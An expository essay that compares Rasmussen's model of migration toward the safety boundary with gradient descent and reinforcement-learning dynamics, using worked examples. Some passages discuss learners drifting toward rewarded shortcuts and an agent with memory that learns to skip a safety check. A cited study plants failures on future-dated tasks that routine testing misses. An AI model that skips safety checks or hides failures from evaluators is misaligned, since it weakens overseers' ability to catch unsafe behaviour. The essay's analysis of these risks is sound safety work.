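# Gradient descent and reinforcement learning compared with Rasmussen's model of migration toward the safety boundary

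## What are the two things being compared?

In safety science, migration is the slow movement of everyday working practice toward the limit beyond which accidents happen. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked for decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory, developed the idea and set it out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). On his account, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations. Two pressures bias these variations, because management wants the work done cheaply and workers want it to take less effort. Together, the pressures move the organisation toward the safety limit, even though nobody is aiming for danger.

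Engineers train most machine-learning systems by a procedure that sounds very similar. A computer estimates a slope from a random sample of data, takes a small step down it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Every step is slightly off because the sample is random. The words "gradient" and "noise" fit both descriptions, and in both something moves downhill along an irregular path.

If the two systems match exactly, a result about one is also a result about the other. Mathematicians can calculate how long a particle sliding down a slope under random kicks takes, on average, to reach a given boundary. A shipping company could then use the same formula to calculate how long its safety margin will last. Likewise, Rasmussen's advice on managing industrial risk would apply to the training of AI systems without further argument. If the two descriptions share only a vocabulary, neither inference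 is sound. The match might also be partial, with some part of the model matching under stated conditions, such as small enough steps. Results that use only that part would then transfer under those conditions. The comparison therefore has to go part by part, which requires a more exact description of both things than the one above.

### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen developed the model because he was dissatisfied with the usual way of explaining accidents. Investigators break the work down into tasks and acts, compare what people did with what their instructions required, and call the difference human error. Rasmussen notes that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases, but he does not think this explains much. Instructions leave open many details of how and when to do the work, and whoever writes the rule for one task cannot foresee that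 the worker will be handling several at once. Nobody follows the rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule, even where breaking it was established practice.

Rasmussen had made part of this case in 1990, in papers on how human error relates to adaptation and learning. An analyst who traces an accident backwards has to stop somewhere, and where they stop depends on whether they want to understand the behaviour, punish someone, or make the system safer. The root cause they report therefore depends partly on their purpose. Rasmussen also treated error as a by-product of learning, since people find the limits of a skill by approaching them and sometimes going past them. On that view, removing every error would also remove the means by which people become good at their work.

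In 1997 he put this adaptation on a map. The map covers all the ways in which people in a work system could do their work, and three boundaries enclose it:

- the boundary to economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot pay its way;
- the boundary to unacceptable work load, beyond which the staff cannot keep up;
- the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which accidents can happen. This is the safety boundary.

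Within these limits, people search for a way of working that suits them, since the job itself does not fully determine how it is done. Rasmussen lists work load, cost-effectiveness, risk of failure and the joy of exploration among the criteria that guide them. Two of these criteria have a steady direction. Workers have ample opportunity to discover an effort gradient, a direction in which the same job takes less work, and management will normally supply a cost gradient, a direction in which the job costs less. A deckhand can tell for himself which way of working is easier, while the pressure to economize reaches him through budgets and timetables. The effort gradient leads away from overwork and the cost gradient leads away from bankruptcy, so on Rasmussen's map they together push toward the safety boundary.

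The search is also irregular, and Rasmussen gives two slightly different explanations for this. In the text, he says that people modify their methods in response to normal changes in local working conditions, and that the resulting variations "call to mind" the Brownian movements of gas molecules, which are constant and random. In the accompanying figure, he attributes the Brownian movements to experiments to improve performance. Experiments have an aim, so they are a weaker counterpart to random noise than changes in working conditions are.

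Rasmussen writes that when a steady push combines with an irregular search, the result "will very likely be a systematic migration" toward the safety boundary. He adds that an error or an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible. He gives no rate or time scale for the movement.

The model also explains why people do not notice the safety boundary and stop. Designers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences, so that one failure alone does no harm. A breach of one defence therefore has no immediate, visible effect. A worker who skips a check sees that all goes well and learns nothing about how much protection remains. Whether the skipped check is dangerous depends on whether people in other departments have let their own defences lapse, which the worker cannot see. Under lasting cost pressure, the defences tend to decay together. Eventually an ordinary variation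 in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. Rasmussen argues that if that person had acted otherwise, another cause would very likely have set it off at another time.

Rasmussen drew this partly from the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a Townsend Thoresen car ferry, left the Belgian port with its bow doors open. The *Los Angeles Times* article *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reports that it carried a full cargo and 543 passengers. Waves swept onto the car decks as the ship neared the open sea, and it capsized. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193, while the formal investigation report of September 1987 listed 188 confirmed deaths.

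Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree whose branches start in different parts of the shipping business. On one branch, equipment added by the shipyard, truck companies' habitual overloading and too many passengers all made the ship less stable. Another branch starts with the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge and the decision to move the *Herald* to the Zeebrugge route, then adds the operations managers' standing orders and time pressure, and ends in a changed docking procedure and unsafe rules of thumb among the crew. Each decision-maker was trying to be cost-effective within one department, and none of them could see the whole tree during daily work.

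Sailing with the bow doors open is an example of an invisible breach. The company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before, according to the ship insurer UK P&I Club in *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Management heard about some of these incidents, but nobody told the captains of the other ferries. The company's standing orders did not cover opening and closing the doors. On the day of the capsizing, the chief officer reported nothing to the captain, and the captain, who had several other matters to attend to, did not confirm that the ship was ready. He was following the system that all the ship's previous captains had used and that the company's senior captain had approved.

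All this fits the claim about breaches without visible effect very well, but it is weaker evidence for migration itself. Migration means a trend, and the five earlier departures with open doors show only that people had got away with the practice, not that it was becoming more common. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, also explained the facts differently. He found a "disease of sloppiness" in the company's management and held that three members of the crew shared responsibility, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Sloppiness is a failing of particular people, whereas competent and conscientious people can together produce migration under steady pressure. It is hard to tell the two apart in hindsight from the record of one accident.

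Rasmussen's analogy with physics is about the level at which to describe a work system. A physicist can describe a gas by the paths and collisions of its particles, or by the conditions at the walls and the gradients within. An accident investigator who lists events, acts and errors is working in the first way. Rasmussen wants to describe human behaviour in the second way, by finding the boundaries of the work space and the gradients across it, without trying to predict each act. He writes down no equation of motion, the axes of his map have no units, and he offers no way to measure how steep either gradient is. These omissions don't make the model wrong, but reading the figure as a particle on a tilted surface adds mathematics that Rasmussen did not supply.

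### The operating point and its margin

Eight years later, Rasmussen returned to the model with Richard Cook, of the anaesthesia department at the University of Chicago. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied it to hospitals and made it more definite. They marked the current position of the whole system as a single operating point on the map. The point moves all the time because the surroundings change, and they consider a system stable when the movements are small and, over time, random. They also qualify the claim about where the cost gradient comes from, writing that management has some influence over the gradients but does not control them directly.

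Their largest addition to the original model is a second line, the marginal boundary, which marks the limit of what an organisation is willing to treat as acceptable. Organisations steer by this line because nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, and only an accident can show its position unambiguously. The 1997 figure already had something like it, a perceived boundary with an error margin, which Rasmussen connected with safety campaigns. Crossing the marginal boundary on purpose violates the organisation's norms. People who find they have crossed it by mistake try to get back at once, and often describe the episode as a near miss.

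The marginal boundary itself can move. It usually jumps inward after a painful and public accident, and may creep outward during long quiet periods. In Cook and Rasmussen's account, the gradients make it attractive to test whether the limit is necessary, so people deliberately go a little beyond it ("flirting with the margin"). Usually no accident follows, because the safety boundary lies further out. The organisation then adjusts its limit to include the new practice, and the next test starts from there. In time the system routinely operates in a region that used to be off limits.

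Such tests are weak evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that each excursion past the margin has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident. Staff would still complete fifty excursions without an accident about 95 percent of the time, so a run of fifty would not prove that the excursions were safe. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the figure would be about 99.5 percent, and the record would barely help staff tell the two risks apart.

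In this version, risk depends on both the position of the operating point and the size of its movements. A stable low-risk system stays far from the safety boundary and moves in small increments. A stable high-risk system works close to the margin and stays safe by keeping its movements small. An unstable system makes sudden large jumps, so it can pass from low risk to high risk in one move. The paper's title refers to one way the jumps grow. When a boiler fills completely with water, or "goes solid" in the slang of nuclear power plants, it abruptly becomes hard to control. A hospital with every bed full behaves rather like that, because it has no slack to absorb a surprise, and one patient's delayed discharge can hold up an operation elsewhere in the building.

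When Cook and Rasmussen wrote, safety work aimed to weaken or oppose the gradients, move the marginal boundary inward, or move the safety boundary outward. They saw little or no work on locating an operating point or measuring how far it moves, so they had no data on the two quantities on which risk depends in their version of the model. Modellers have since written their own equations for Rasmussen's model in a system-dynamics simulation (a computer model built from accumulating quantities and feedback loops), and its runs reproduce the behaviour he described.

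### Gradient descent

With machine learning the equations come first. A model in this field is a formula that contains adjustable numbers, the parameters. Large models have billions of them, but one is enough to show how training works. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does with its current parameters. The gradient of the loss is its slope: for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that makes the loss fall:

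θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the parameters, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The engineer chooses the learning rate η (eta), a small positive number that scales the step. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old θ.

In an invented example, a deliberately crude model predicts that every customer will wait θ minutes at a counter. The three recorded waits are 2, 4 and 9 minutes, and the loss is the average of the squared errors. The slope of this loss is 2(θ − 5), where 5 is the average wait. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the slope is −10, so the first step moves θ to 1 and the loss falls from 33.7 to 24.7. At θ = 1 the slope is −8, so the next step moves θ to 1.8. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and θ approaches 5, where the slope is zero.

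With three records the computer can use all of them at every step. With a very large collection of documents that would cost too much, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" means random). The computer draws a small random batch of the data, calculates the slope on that batch alone, and steps:

θ ← θ − η g

where g is the slope on the batch. Let the batch in the example be a single record. From θ = 0, the record of 2 minutes leads to 0.4, the record of 4 minutes to 0.8 and the record of 9 minutes to 1.8. None of these is the step that the full data would have given, but their average is exactly 1.0, which is. SGD is right on average and wrong nearly every time.

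Ordinary gradient descent stops at the minimum, θ = 5. The errors in SGD persist there, so it moves to 4.4, 4.8 or 5.8, depending on the record it draws, and then partly back. As long as the learning rate stays fixed, θ keeps jittering around the best value. This jitter is the obvious candidate for a counterpart to Rasmussen's Brownian movements, though whether it is Brownian in the mathematical sense depends on how the errors are distributed.

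### Learning from reward

Each record in that example contained the right answer, which a reinforcement learning agent is not given. The agent takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward. A low reward does not show which action would have earned more. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to achieve a high expected reward, J. This is the average reward that the policy would earn over many tries. We can also describe this as minimizing a loss, where the loss is −J.

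The difficulty is to find a slope. The reward comes from outside the model, often from a process for which nobody has a formula, so the computer cannot differentiate it. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem with a short piece of algebra. Consider one situation and one choice. The expected reward is the sum, over all actions a, of the probability π(a) of taking that action times its reward r(a). The parameters affect only the probabilities, so the slope of J is the sum of r(a) ∇π(a). Now ∇π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of the logarithm of π(a). Substitute this, and the slope of J becomes the sum of π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a), which is an average over actions that the policy itself would choose. An average of that kind needs no formula for the reward. The agent can act, and the computer can use what comes back:

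θ ← θ + η r ∇log π(a)

The sign is now a plus because the aim is to increase the reward. The update makes the action just taken more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. This is the simplest policy-gradient rule, called REINFORCE. When a task takes many actions, the rule adds up the slopes for all of them and replaces r with the total reward. Developers use refined versions of it to train language models.

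This example also uses one parameter and invented numbers. A delivery robot chooses between a short route with reward 3 and a long route with reward 1. Its policy takes the short route with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 gives an even chance and a higher θ favours the short route. The slope of the logarithm of the chosen route's probability is 1 − p for the short route and −p for the long one. The robot starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If it takes the short route, θ rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of the short route rises to about 0.54. If it takes the long route, θ falls by 0.05, and that probability drops to about 0.49. The second update makes the worse route more likely because its reward was positive. Each case comes up half the time, so the average change in θ is +0.05. This equals the learning rate times the exact slope of J at this point, 0.1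 × 0.5.

The randomness in this example comes from the policy's choices, whereas in the waiting-time example it came from drawing records that were the same whatever the value of θ. The policy also determines which data training uses next. As p approaches 1, the robot hardly ever takes the long route. If that route later improved, training would be slow to reflect the change, because the robot would seldom collect the higher reward.

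Neither update rule contains a term for safety. Each uses a loss or a reward, the gradient computed from it, a learning rate and a source of random error. Anything else the designers care about affects the parameters only by changing one of these.

### The parts to match

Each part of Rasmussen's model has a candidate counterpart in training:

- **What moves.** An operating point moves through possible ways of working. A set of parameters moves through the possible values of those parameters, and the behaviour of the model changes with it.
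- **The gradients.** Management supplies a cost gradient and workers find an effort gradient. In training, a computer calculates or estimates the slope of a loss.
- **The noise.** People vary their methods as conditions change, or experiment to improve them. SGD draws random batches, and a policy draws random actions.
- **The boundary.** Past the safety boundary accidents can happen. For a learner, the candidate is the edge of the unsafe set, the region of parameters or policies whose behaviour is unacceptable.
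- **The counter-pressure.** Organisations run safety campaigns. Engineers can add penalties to the loss.
- **The outcome.** Rasmussen expects migration toward the safety boundary. Training ends somewhere too, and an observer can check where.

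## What moves, and through what space?

Rasmussen never settled what moves in his model. His comparison with "the molecules of a gas" suggests many workers, each varying their own methods. Elsewhere in the same paper he writes that "activities" migrate, and in another place that "organisational behaviour" does. By 2005, Cook and Rasmussen were using a single operating point to represent a whole hospital. Hochstein pointed out the ambiguity in a 2021 essay, *Transgressing the boundaries*. The 1997 figure looks like a system plotted as a point in a state space (the set of all conditions it could be in), but Rasmussen presented it as a model of the people inside the system and called the space a "work space".

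The choice of what the operating point represents affects what the model can predict. Suppose an inspector scores ten ferry crews on how far they have relaxed their checks, and accidents become possible at 9. If all ten crews score 6, none has reached that threshold. If nine score 5.6 and one scores 9.6, the average is still 6, but one crew is above the threshold. An operating point that represented the average would look equally safe in both cases.

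Physicists have a standard way to handle this. They give every molecule in a gas its own coordinates, so the whole gas is one point in a space with many dimensions. In the same way, ten crews with one score each make one point in a ten-dimensional space, and their scores stay separate. This also suits Rasmussen's point that one actor's safe limit depends on other actors' defences. On a map of one crew's habits, the boundary would move whenever the shipyard changed something, but in the joint space it can stay fixed. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2005 paper uses this construction, but it allows both of their descriptions to be true.

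This reading also brings an organisation closest to a learner, because a model with a billion parameters is one point in a space of a billion dimensions. But one procedure calculates the change to every parameter at once from the same loss, while crews, managers and shipyards each respond to their own pressures. A hundred deckhands also do the job in slightly different ways, whereas a hundred copies of one model share a single policy and all change together if the company installs new parameters.

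### Parameters and behaviour

In Rasmussen's model, a crew's position is its way of working, and the boundaries are limits on behaviour. Training instead changes a learner's position in a space of parameters. These parameters determine the learner's behaviour, but an observer cannot infer them from that behaviour.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many ways that different parameters can give the same outputs. A neural network passes its input through layers of small calculating units. In the simplest case, an engineer swaps two similar units in a layer, together with all their connections, and the network's outputs stay the same. A layer of ten such units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Another case involves a common kind of unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If an engineer multiplies the weights going into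 the unit by ten and divides the weights coming out by ten, the network's outputs again stay the same. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a continuous family of such equivalents in the part that relates words to one another. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that internal activity can still differ even where the outputs agree on every possible input.

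This redundancy complicates the comparison because equivalent parameters need not move in equivalent ways under ordinary gradient descent. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another: output = w₂w₁x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return the input unchanged. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small gradient step changes the product w₂w₁ in proportion to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. Two learners with the same behaviour, loss and learning rate therefore start to behave differently at the first step, because one changes its behaviour about fifty times as fast as the other.

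The same behaviour in a learner can come with different next steps, depending on its parameters, so nobody can draw the learner's arrows on a map of behaviour alone. Rasmussen can draw his arrows on such a map because he assumes that the pressures on people depend on how they are working, which is reasonable for a crew.

Distances don't carry over reliably either. A deckhand can adopt a new habit with the bow doors without changing how the ticket office works, but a network uses the same parameters in many situations, so one small change to them can alter what it does in many of them at once. DQN is a method that learns to estimate how good each action is and then usually takes the one with the highest estimate. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari video games, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of all states.

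The 10 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously because DQN's preferred action flips whenever two nearly equal estimates change places, which a tiny step can cause. In the same circumstances, a policy that assigns probabilities might go only from 50.1 to 49.9 percent, a change nobody would notice. The figure also comes from a method and a set of games quite different from today's language models. But it is enough to show that small parameter steps do not guarantee small changes in behaviour. An engineer who keeps every step small has therefore not established the small movements of the operating point that Cook and Rasmussen treat as a mark of a stable system.

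### How steepness depends on distance

Gradient descent moves in the direction of steepest descent, meaning the largest fall in loss per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how we choose to measure distance. Suppose a ferry company could save €10 for each minute it cuts from the checks before departure, and €10 for each crew member it takes off the deck. With minutes and crew members as the units, the steepest way to lower costs removes one crew member for every minute cut. Measuring the checks in seconds leaves the costs unchanged but changes the steepest path. Each second cut saves only about 17 cents, so the path now removes one crew member for every sixtieth of a second cut and leaves the checks almost intact.

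In general, steepest descent follows

dθ/dt = −G⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

where G is a matrix (a table of numbers) that encodes how to measure the length of a step. Plain gradient descent counts each parameter in its own units and weights them all equally, which makes G disappear from the formula. As long as G gives every possible step a positive length, sufficiently small steps lower the loss whichever G the engineer picks. The direction, the speed and the place where the path ends up can all depend on G.

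Rasmussen's plane has no such measure. An arrow on it can mean that work gets cheaper or easier in that direction, and this holds in any units. But the arrow can't show how fast an organisation will move, or which part of the safety boundary it will reach first. In a real company, the measure would have to reflect how hard each change is to make. For example, a manager who can cut a minute with a memo but needs a union's agreement to remove a deckhand will mostly cut minutes.

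Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to measure distance to a limit in one narrow kind of system. His observer program counts how often software repeats a failed request and compares the share of repeats with a limit set by engineers. It measures distance using the logarithms of ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 repeats per 100 first attempts counts as the same change as a rise from 10 to 20. When the engineers tightened the limits from 50 to 20 percent of attempts, the computed distance to the nearest limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software's behavior had not changed.

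He also tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice. In 250 trials, the experimenters gradually shifted processor time between software components while two versions of a detector monitored for the change. The version using log-ratios raised the alarm earlier than the one using plain shares in 207 trials, at the same time in 40 and later in 3, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. Krasnovsky warns that he did not separate the effect of the measure from the effects of calibration. His limits are also administrative and have no established link to actual failures, and he does not measure organisational pressures. He has given one system an operating point with units, and he treats the geometry as a choice that the analyst must justify.

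### A shortcut that is seldom tried

Reinforcement learning has a widely studied alternative to the plain measure. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, whatever happens to the raw parameters. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) sets out, the calculation uses the Fisher information matrix F, which averages the products of the slopes of the log-probabilities over the situations and actions that the policy produces. The update becomes

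θ ← θ + η F⁻¹ ∇J

with a substitute for the inverse where F has none. Two parameter settings with the same behaviour but different scalings, like (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) above, then change their behaviour at the same rate in the limit of small steps. In that respect the natural gradient makes a learner more like Rasmussen's map.

How much this matters shows up in an example with two actions and invented numbers. A policy takes a shortcut with probability p and the usual route otherwise, and the shortcut earns 0.2 more reward. As with the delivery robot, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the slope of expected reward is 0.2p(1 − p). If training follows the exact slope in very small steps, θ moves at that speed. The probability moves at p(1 − p) times the speed of θ, which gives

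dp/dt = 0.2p²(1 − p)²

For the natural gradient we need F. The slopes of the log-probability are 1 − p and −p, as they were for the robot, so the average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Dividing the slope of the reward by this leaves 0.2. The parameter now climbs at a constant speed however rare the shortcut is, and

dp/dt = 0.2p(1 − p)

A third option is to treat p itself as the parameter, in which case the plain gradient is just 0.2. Solving the three equations gives the time each learner needs before it takes the shortcut half the time:

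| What the learner counts as distance | dp/dt | Time from p = 0.01 | Time from p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in θ (plain gradient) | 0.2p²(1 − p)² | 541 | about 50,000 |
| Change in action probabilities (natural gradient) | 0.2p(1 − p) | 23 | 46 |
| Change in p | 0.2 | 2.45 | 2.5 |

One unit of time is 1/η updates, or a hundred updates at a learning rate of 0.01. All three learners climb the same reward. Making the shortcut a hundred times rarer doubles the natural gradient's time and multiplies the plain gradient's by more than ninety. The plain gradient's time also depends on how the policy is parameterized. If the engineer gives each of the two actions its own score instead of using a single θ, that time falls from 541 to about 270, though the policy can do nothing that it couldn't do before.

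The plain gradient is slow when the policy seldom takes the shortcut, for two reasons. Adjusting θ hardly changes the average reward, so θ gets only a weak push. And when the shortcut's probability p is near zero, a given change in θ hardly alters p. A plain policy-gradient learner therefore moves very little toward a rarely tried shortcut, however rewarding it would be once found.

This also holds for more than two actions. For policies that keep a separate score for every action in every situation, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the slope for a score is proportional to the product of how often the situation arises, the probability of the action there, and the action's advantage, which is how much better it does than the policy's own average. If a shortcut is available in only one situation in a hundred, the slope for its score is a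 further hundred times smaller.

With three actions, the learner can also head toward the wrong one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example in which a learner starts out taking the best action (reward 1.0) 1 percent of the time, a nearly-as-good one (0.9) 5 percent of the time and a bad one (0.1) the rest. At the start, the second-best action gets a push more than four times as strong as the best one, because the learner tries it more often. The policy moves toward the second-best action and needs over 7,000 iterations to get away from it. The bad action contributes by lowering the average reward, which makes the second-best action look better by comparison. The two-action example has no worse third action, so the learner is only slow to adopt the shortcut.

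Mei and Osband propose a modified gradient that gives more weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average. They prove that it avoids the trap when each situation has its own scores, but give a counterexample where situations share parameters, as they do in any neural network. In a test with a small shared network, the modified gradient still recovered from bad starting points faster than the plain one. The engineer's choice of update rule therefore partly determines which shortcuts a learner finds and in what order. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient in their own ways, so the figure of 541 does not predict the time for any real system. The starting probability matters at least as much as the update rule. From p = 0.1, the plain gradient needs only about 66 time units.

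Organisations whose workers copy one another may behave more like the natural-gradient learner than the plain one. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) expresses the average motion under the natural gradient as the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that multiply according to their success. The share of an action grows in proportion to its present share and its lead over the average. Copying within a crew would lead to the same equation. If p is the share of workers who use the shortcut, they meet workers who don't at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). If the chance of copying is also proportional to the gain, then dp/dt = 0.2p(1 − p) in suitable units of time. This is only a plausible guess about crews. A deckhand may well be quicker than either learner, because he can think of an easier method without trying it, and after one success he can adopt it for good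 and tell the rest of the crew.

Single runs of a learner may not look much like these smooth curves, either. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that the natural gradient, when estimated from one sampled action, divides the update by that action's probability. Suppose the usual route gives a reward of 0, the shortcut gives 0.2, the learning rate is 0.01 and p starts at 0.0001. Nothing changes until the learner first tries the shortcut, and after 4,600 updates (the 46 time units in the table) about 63 percent of runs would not have tried it. In the others, the first try adds 20 to θ and takes p from 0.0001 to above 0.9999 in one step. The curve fairly describes an average over very many samples per update.

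### When the point moves

Workers in Rasmussen's model adapt continually as they work. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes, without any organised retraining, in ways that offset the intended gain in safety.

A learner's parameters move only during training. In ordinary deployment, the model uses the same parameters for every request. Its actions depend on the input, and may differ on the same input if it chooses them at random, but its policy stays fixed. Even if a deployed model takes a shortcut a thousand times and it works every time, the model is no more likely to take it again. Migration therefore has no counterpart in the parameters during ordinary deployment. The people who use the model do keep adapting, however, and if they check its output less carefully each month, their own operating point can migrate even though the model hasn't changed.

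A model's risk can change even when its parameters are fixed. In *Transgressing the boundaries*, Hochstein contrasts Rasmussen's map with the work of David Woods, another safety researcher, who thinks in terms of an envelope, the range of inputs that a system can handle. An aircraft's envelope, for example, has limits on speed and altitude. A model with frozen parameters can leave its envelope when the requests change, as when customers begin to ask about a product that did not exist during training. The model has not moved in parameter space and its policy is the same function, but the new requests use different parts of that function.

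An agent's behaviour can also change through memory. Suppose an agent writes notes at the end of each task and reads them at the start of the next. Its action probabilities, π(a | s, m), now depend on the notes m as well as the situation s. The rule π is still fixed, but m changes as the agent works. An agent that records "skipping the second check saved ten minutes" may skip it again tomorrow without any further training. This is closer to how Rasmussen's workers adapt than any of the update rules are. Results about gradient descent do not apply to it, because no loss determines what goes into the notes. Whether the notes move behaviour in a steady direction depends on what the agent writes down and how it reads it.

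In continual learning, the parameters keep changing during use, so training and deployment are no longer separate. The equations for the learner then apply in deployment too, but the data change as the world and the policy change, so the slope changes while the learner moves along it.

Most developers retrain only from time to time, so the model stays fixed between versions and changes abruptly with each new one. Rasmussen describes a similar pattern in industry, where central planners run a company to a fixed plan and revise it at the end of the period using the accumulated results. That strategy can handle only the disturbances that the planners foresaw. He thought risk management in a fast-changing society needed continuous feedback.

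Even frequent retraining may leave part of the behaviour unchanged. To show this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, first trained a language model on transcripts from several invented characters, each good at some kinds of task and bad at others, so that the model behaved like a mixture of them. Reinforcement learning then mostly changed which character the model expressed rather than the characters themselves. In a simplified analysis with plain gradients, the share of any character that earns less reward than the best one shrinks toward zero. If two characters are equally good on the training tasks, the one with the larger initial share pulls further ahead because it gets a stronger push, as more familiar actions do in the examples above.

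In one version, the tasks were dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Another round of training, on 2026 tasks, fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. The parameters moved in every round, while performance on the following year's tasks stayed as bad as before. A developer who tested each newly trained model on the current year's tasks would see success every time. Barzdukas and colleagues planted this pattern deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

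## Does a learner have a cost gradient and an effort gradient?

The cost gradient that management supplies clearly corresponds to the reward or loss that developers write. A counterpart to the effort gradient is harder to find, because a network does not tire and its update rules do not make one action more strenuous than another.

### Cost as a term in the reward

Developers who want several things from a model usually score each of them, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. With two objectives the reward is R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

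∇J = w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂

This part of the correspondence with Rasmussen's map is exact. Two pressures on one point add as vectors, and increasing the weight on one makes its vector longer without changing its direction.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of its accuracy is (3, 1) while the gradient of its readability is (−2, 2). If the reward adds accuracy and readability with equal weights, its gradient is (1, 3), and a small step in that direction improves both. If the developers triple the weight on readability, the gradient becomes (−3, 7), and a small step makes the model more readable but less accurate, even though the reward still includes accuracy.

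*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek added rewards in this way. The reward for the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for correct answers and one for putting the working and the answer in the required format. The model often mixed languages in its chain of thought, the working before its answer. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third score, the proportion of words in the target language. The model's output became easier to read, but its performance fell slightly.

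The gradient of a summed reward is the sum of the gradients of its terms. The optimiser's step is not always the sum of the steps it would take for each term alone, because many optimisers rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

The pressure on a deckhand is much less specific. Rasmussen writes that the people at the top of an organisation state its objectives in general terms, and that people further down interpret them for their own circumstances. People can carry out each objective in several ways, so the possible responses multiply on the way down. The criteria they work by are often implicit in local practice and hard to spell out. After the same budget cut, one crew may load faster, another may skip a check, and a third may complain until the manager restores the money.

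A learner does not do this kind of interpreting. If the developers took something for granted and left it out of the reward, the gradient will not reflect it.

### When several pressures form one slope

A learner with a single loss moves on a landscape, in which one quantity gives the height at every point. Rasmussen's figure suggests a landscape as well, but a set of pressures need not have one. Let F₁ be the push along x and F₂ the push along y, both varying smoothly over the plane. They are the slope of a single quantity exactly when

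∂F₁/∂y = ∂F₂/∂x

at every point. If the quantity exists, both sides are its second derivative taken in a different order, so they have to agree.

Cost and effort would pass this test if each pushed on the whole operating point, because the sum of two gradients is the gradient of the sum. But suppose a manager sets the timetable, x, to lower the cost C, while a crew sets its checking routine, y, to lower its effort E. Each adjusts only their own variable, so this is a game in the mathematical sense. The pushes come from the slope of C along x and the slope of E along y, so the test requires ∂²C/∂x∂y = ∂²E/∂x∂y. This means the crew's routine has to change the manager's incentive exactly as much as the timetable changes the crew's, and nothing about a shipping company guarantees that.

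In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) study games whose players are mostly neural networks, each descending its own loss. They see no reason to expect the players' combined updates to follow the gradient of a single function. Their first example is a pair of players with opposite losses. In the simplest version, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to minimise −xy.

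In this example, x could be the number of checks a crew skips above its usual number, and y the number of visits an inspector makes above the usual number. The crew gains less from skipping when the inspector visits often, and the inspector gains more from visiting when the crew skips a lot. The push on x is −y and the push on y is x. The two sides of the test, −1 and 1, are not equal, so no landscape exists.

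If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − 0.1y, y ← y + 0.1x

The point moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continues around the origin. The inspector responds to laxity with more visits, the crew complies, the inspector visits less often, and the crew relaxes again. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. After 100 steps, the point has circled the origin about one and a half times, and its distance from the origin has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

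The path circles because of the game, but it also moves outward because of the size of the steps. With steps of 0.01, and ten times as many, the distance grows by only about 5 percent. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a closed circle.

Even a steady pull toward the middle may not be enough to settle such a system. Balduzzi and colleagues give one player the loss ½x² + 10xy and the other ½y² − 10xy, which combines a weak pull toward the origin with a strong rotation. Gradient descent converges extremely slowly at a learning rate of 0.01, diverges slowly at 0.032 and rapidly at 0.1. The pull alone would bring the players to the origin at any learning rate below 2, but the rotation lowers that limit to about 0.02.

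Players with directly opposed interests can still share a single landscape. If one player chooses x to minimise x² + y² and the other chooses y to minimise −(x² + y²), the function x² − y² gives both of their pushes. This works because neither player's choice changes the slope that the other faces.

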